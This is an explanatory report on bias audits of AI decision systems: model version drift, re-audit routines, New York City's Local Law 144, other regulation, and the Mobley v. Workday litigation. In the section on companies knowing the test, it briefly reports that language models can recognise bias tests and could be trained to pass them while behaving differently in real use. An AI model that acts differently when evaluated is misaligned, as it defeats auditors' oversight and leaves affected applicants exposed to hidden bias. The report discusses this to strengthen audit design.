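Facchini calls it version drift when a supplier keeps a model but changes how it runs, for example through new default settings. In July 2026, Anthropic relaunched Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and the same underlying model. Product drift occurs when the supplier replaces or removes the model behind a name. For example, since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

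A customer can't reliably tell from the answers whether a supplier has replaced the model or changed how it runs. GPT-4.1's results could have changed because OpenAI altered the service, which its documentation says happens a few times a year, or because it silently replaced the model. The distinction still helps with planning, because suppliers usually give a date for replacing a model but often not for changing how it runs.

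Facchini also compared the notice that suppliers promise with the notice they gave:

| Supplier or host | Stated notice for standard models | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Google | None for stable models | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
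| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet for Claude Fable 5.1 |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave about half the notice stated in their own policies. OpenAI allows itself a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason in this case. None of the public contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, though a large customer may be able to negotiate better terms. New York City lets employers rely on a hiring audit for a year, which is much longer than any of the stated notice periods.

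### Whether the bias outlasts the evidence

Facchini argues that language models can share a bias because they learn from similar data, so the bias can persist when a supplier changes the model. But audit evidence describes one model on one date, and it no longer applies once the model changes.

An audit of a retired model can't describe its replacement, so the argument about evidence is convincing even without the GPT-4.1 result. The argument about persistence holds well for elite universities in this task. In the October round, the preference for these universities was significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

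But Facchini chose to study this preference partly because it was large and present across models, so its persistence is weak evidence about other biases. An investor may also learn something about a founder's abilities from a degree, so the preference could persist for a reason that doesn't apply to race. The audit's results for origin were much less stable. French names lost their advantage on GPT-4.1, and removing a single name reversed some of the smaller origin effects. In the hiring tests, too, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names while most later models favoured Black ones. The preference for female founders appeared in all 16 runs, but its effect size (d) ranged from 0.07 to 0.54.

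This is one researcher's study of one kind of decision, and Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds. Each model had only one repeat run, so nobody knows how much results normally vary. Claude Fable 5.1's university effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same name. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. In earlier research, one team found large changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, while another found that GPT-3.5's answers on 18 common decision biases were largely consistent between versions.

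The safest assumption for an organisation is that a bias found in the old model may still be present in the new one, and that finding no bias in the old model is weak evidence that the new one has none.

### A routine for re-auditing

The organisation should save the model name it requested, the version the supplier reports, the date, the full prompt, the settings and any threshold. Facchini could rule out a changed prompt because the saved files from both years were identical, but had no record from 2025 of which model had answered. A version log won't reveal every change, since the version reported for Claude Fable 5.1 was the same in both of its rounds.

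The organisation also needs a fixed set of matched cases to rerun. Running the set several times at the start, on different days, shows how much the results vary when nothing is known to have changed. The set should include several versions of the task, because the university effect on Mistral's model was 2.7 times as large for some pitches as for others. It should also cover each stage of the decision, or the organisation could miss a shift like DeepSeek's.

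A fixed set of test cases can't detect a change in the applicants. In the recruitment campaign example, a matched test would have found no bias before or after the campaign. The organisation therefore has to keep calculating selection and error rates on live cases as well, including a random sample of those that the system didn't flag.

Several events should lead to a new test:

- The supplier announces a retirement, a redirect or a new version, or the reported version changes.
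- The organisation changes the prompt or the threshold, or corrects a bias.
- The system moves from test data to live cases, or to a new group of people.
- The mix of applicants shifts, or complaints from one group rise.

Some changes are unannounced, so the organisation should also rerun the fixed set on a schedule. A monthly run would often be cheap enough.

Before each test, the organisation should decide how large a change would matter. A small test can easily miss a real change, so it is better to check whether the whole range of plausible changes falls within this margin. GPT-4.1's university effect changed by −0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to −0.03. This interval falls within a margin of 0.20 but not one of 0.10. For French names, the interval ran from −0.42 to −0.19, which extends beyond the 0.20 margin, so the organisation would need a full new audit.

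Narrow margins need a lot of data. If a system selects about half of each group, measuring a change in the gap to within 2 percentage points takes about 9,600 separate applications per group in each round. A margin of 5 points takes about 1,500. Using matched cases reduces these numbers, but repeating the same few names doesn't help much. Facchini's comparison used 5,400 calls per run but only six names per origin, so it could reliably detect changes in the origin effects only if they were about 0.26 to 0.35 or larger.

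When a supplier announces a replacement, the organisation can run the old and new models on the same cases on the same day, before it switches. Three months' notice leaves enough time for this, but a supplier that gives only a removal date may not. An organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep the old version for as long as it likes, though it still has to watch for changes in the people who apply.

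## What the law requires of audits and who gets access

Most organisations decide for themselves whether to audit an AI system, how often, and who sees the results. New York City is an exception for AI used in hiring and promotion. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from screening people with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first laws in the world to require an independent audit of an algorithm for bias.

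### What a New York audit contains

The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either, during the audit. The audit has to report:

- The selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women.
- For a tool that scores people, the share of each group who score above the median for all applicants, with impact ratios based on those shares.
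- The number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

The employer must publish these figures and the source of the data on its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but this law doesn't require the employer to offer one.

The law doesn't require audits to test for bias by age or disability, or to check whether differences are statistically significant. It also sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although applicants could still sue under other discrimination laws.

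Comparing scores with the median can miss a gap too. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33.

An auditor may exclude from the impact ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This makes sense in a small audit, where such a group might be a dozen people. In the pymetrics records, however, 2% would be about 84,000 applications, so a group with tens of thousands of applications could be left out.

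Audits must normally use records of real decisions, which can come from several employers. An employer that already uses the tool may rely on pooled records only if it has contributed its own. The rule sets no minimum contribution, so an employer could add 200 applications to a pool of 200,000 and publish a ratio that reveals almost nothing about its own hiring. Pooling also hides gaps at particular positions. Auditors can use test data when there are too few real records for the audit to be "statistically significant", a term the rule doesn't define.

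### Employers that decide the law doesn't cover them

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rule defines this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight is not covered. Yet people in the University of Washington experiment usually followed strongly biased advice even though the choice was theirs, so a tool can influence a decision more than its formal weight suggests.

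Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, and they don't have to report that decision. In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has decided that its tool isn't covered. The researchers called this problem "null compliance". Bommasani and colleagues cite employers' discretion as a reason for the law's limited effect.

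The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for catching violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the department had found one. The 17 instances are unproven, but such a large difference suggests the department was missing most of the problems visible on public websites.

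According to a summary of the review reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. An employer that publishes a poor ratio therefore invites more scrutiny than one that publishes nothing. In theory, the penalties could outweigh the advantage of publishing nothing, since each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Fines run up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, so using an unaudited tool for a year could cost about $546,000. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

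### Europe, the states and the federal government

The EU's AI Act will cover far more than hiring, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The 2027 date replaces the August 2026 date that Bommasani and colleagues give for hiring systems.

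The Act will require developers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, document their systems, make human oversight possible, and monitor the systems after they sell them. This is more work than New York's law requires, but developers of hiring tools can assess their own compliance without an outside auditor, and the Act doesn't require a public table of impact ratios.

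US states have mostly extended their discrimination laws to AI rather than copied New York's audit:

- Illinois has, since January 2026, prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers also have to tell people when they use AI for these decisions.
- California's rules, in force since October 2025, don't require a bias test, but they make testing relevant evidence in a discrimination case, including how good and how recent it was and what the employer did about the results.
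- Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, with a duty of reasonable care and regular impact assessments. In 2025 it postponed the start to June 2026 while legislators argued over changes, so the 2024 text is not a safe guide to employers' current duties.
- Connecticut has, since October 2026, barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

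The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases (Executive Order 14281). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had already taken down its guidance on AI and adverse impact. In September 2025 the EEOC told staff to close all their disparate-impact investigations, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding.

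One of the closed investigations concerned Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, who said delivery quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this harmed women more than men. She sued the EEOC, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed the case because she had no standing to challenge the agency's choice of investigations. The judge suggested she could sue Amazon directly.

Executive orders can't repeal the federal statutes, which still make disparate impact unlawful. The practical loss may be smaller than it seems, since the EEOC had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). But an agency can demand hiring records before anyone sues, while a rejected applicant usually has no evidence except a rejection email.

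### Mobley v. Workday

The main private case is against Workday, whose software employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from companies that used it. Three other applicants have since joined him. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* traces the case up to December 2025, and lawyers' reports cover the later rulings:

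- In January 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint but let Mobley revise it.
- In July 2024, she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and ruled that Workday was not an employment agency. The disparate-impact claims went ahead. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that she found it plausible that employers had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to Workday, which would make it their agent.
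- In May 2025, she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age claim.
- In March 2026, she ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law.
- In June 2026, she allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from there. She struck out a new argument that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same tools to hire its own staff.
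- In July 2026, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that she had refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately.

In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing considers Workday's argument on age weak because courts have heard such claims from applicants for years. But as Workday told HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have held that the age law doesn't allow applicants to bring them. Those decisions don't bind courts in California, but because courts disagree, a higher court could still overturn Lin's ruling.

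Nobody has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The judge ruled on the complaints by assuming that the alleged facts were true, as the court did in the Kentucky case on face recognition. She has allowed the applicants to try to prove that Workday acted as an agent of employers. HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* goes too far in saying that she has already ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer.

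*Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* sets out what each side would have to prove. The applicants must identify a specific practice and show that it has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The defence can then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win by identifying an equally effective, less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

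The applicants allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce past bias. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, also reports their claims that some rejections came within hours and that Mobley's degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, could have revealed his race. Fast rejections suggest automation, but an employer's own simple rule about qualifications could also produce them. The Morehouse argument is plausible, though some language models favoured applicants linked to Morehouse in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

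Workday denies the claims. Its *Trust by Design* says that the company's AI doesn't make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson says the technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits. Ignoring protected traits wouldn't settle a disparate-impact claim, since the pymetrics models didn't use race either.

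Workday has a better argument against treating the applicants as one group. In September 2026 the applicants asked the judge to certify the case as a class action. In November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on. The applicants' declarations list 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not, and Workday says people report the same rejections and silence from both groups. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those who joined the age claim.

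If that is right, many of the 15,000 may have no claim, since membership is limited to people the AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened. But similar stories of rejection from both sets of employers don't show that the tools had no effect. Showing that would require comparing rejection rates by group. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

### What each kind of access can show

Workday also says in its filings that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data the applicants had obtained didn't include it. The applicants had tried to get more data, but in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that Workday's contract gives customers ownership of that data, so the judge found that Workday didn't control it. When the applicants had demanded the data from customers, some had told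 them to ask Workday. Even with a court's help, people can struggle to get the records they need to measure selection rates.

Three studies of hiring show how much the findings depend on access:

| Access | Example | What it showed | What it couldn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Gao and colleagues tested 14 language models through public interfaces | Whether a name changes a model's answer | Whether any employer uses the model that way, or how many applicants it affects |
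| Decision records | Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million pymetrics applications | Gaps at individual positions, and people whom the models rejected repeatedly | Whether a less discriminatory model was available, or whom employers hired |
| Code and one model's data | An earlier audit, funded by pymetrics | Whether the company's checks before release worked as it said | What happened to real applicants |

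Code and training data are the hardest of these to get, but seeing them didn't reveal the gaps that the decision records later did. A good audit would combine records with access to the model. Bommasani and colleagues came closest to this because pymetrics agreed to run its models on 1,000 applicants for them, though they still had to rely on the company to run the models correctly.

The researchers controlled the study's design and interpretation. Their agreement with the company limited its review of drafts and gave it no veto over publication. With a right to "approve" publication, the company could have blocked the findings or delayed them until the software was obsolete.

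Apart from the limits on sharing and keeping the data, the agreement's main weakness was that it was voluntary. A vendor that expects bad results has little reason to sign such an agreement, so the firms that do are probably not typical. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their own findings will discourage others from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for online platforms with at least 45 million EU users.

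### When a company knows the test

A company that knows how an auditor will test its system can prepare for that test without making the system fairer. New York's formula is public and the audit is annual, so a vendor can calculate the ratios in advance and adjust the model until the ratios look acceptable. There seems to be no public case of a hiring vendor rigging an audit, but models can pass a test and still fail in use without any deceit. Pymetrics' models passed the company's own checks, and some then failed on real applicants.

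Language models are also harder to audit because they can sometimes recognise a test of bias, as Vohra and Ravikiran found. A developer could train a model to answer such tests carefully without changing how it behaves in ordinary use.

Auditors can make it harder for a vendor to prepare for a test by choosing the cases themselves, keeping them secret until the test, and confirming that the version they test is the one in use. An audit of real decisions is harder to prepare for, because the system made those decisions before the auditor asked for the records, but the auditor needs the complete log rather than a selection the vendor made.

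### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Applicants gave their details to apply for a job, and even records without names can identify people. Competitors could copy a model, and applicants who knew exactly how it scores answers could tailor theirs. These reasons support controlled access, like the access pymetrics gave, more than they support refusing access.

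The argument for keeping a company's own bias tests secret is that its lawyers might advise it not to test if every test could become evidence against it. Attorney–client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, reduces that risk. According to Houston Harbaugh, Workday tested one of its tools under its lawyers' direction and limited the results to people who needed them for legal advice. Beeler ruled that the applicants couldn't have the data, the code or the results.

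Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to organise their testing the same way. This may well lead to more testing, but outsiders can't learn the results. Workday had also told the public in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias. The applicants argued that this gave up its privilege, but Beeler disagreed because the company had mentioned only that the tests existed. That is a reasonable reading of privilege, but it lets a company gain trust from tests that nobody else can examine.

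The protection has limits. Beeler relied on Workday's statements that the tests were for legal advice and not for business use, and that it hadn't given the data to a regulator. A company that wants a California court to give it credit for careful testing would probably have to reveal the results.

### Whether audits should be mandatory

Supporters of mandatory audits can point to this problem. Lawyers can't keep a published impact ratio secret, and an applicant who has only a rejection email can use it as a reason to investigate. A legal duty also covers vendors that would never volunteer for an audit. Without one, researchers and courts have only what companies choose to record and share. Sarah Bana, one of the pymetrics researchers, told HCAMag that "everything feels quite voluntary right now".

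Critics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because an employer with a certificate stops looking for bias. New York's law doesn't require audits to test for age bias, and it lets employers decide whether it covers them. It also allows audits to use pooled data. Pymetrics' pooled figures, for example, would have looked fine in a New York audit.

These are mostly objections to New York's version of the law, and stricter rules could address many of them. The city could require ratios for each position with enough applicants, measured at the cutoff the employer uses, and make employers that claim an exemption file a short statement saying why. Stricter tests would cost more, though, and none of these changes would help much unless the city also checked employers that publish nothing.

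Even without a new law, employers can require vendors by contract to provide selection rates for each position and group, as Bana recommends. She also suggests advancing a small random sample of the people the software would reject and tracking how they perform, to see whether the software is turning away good candidates.
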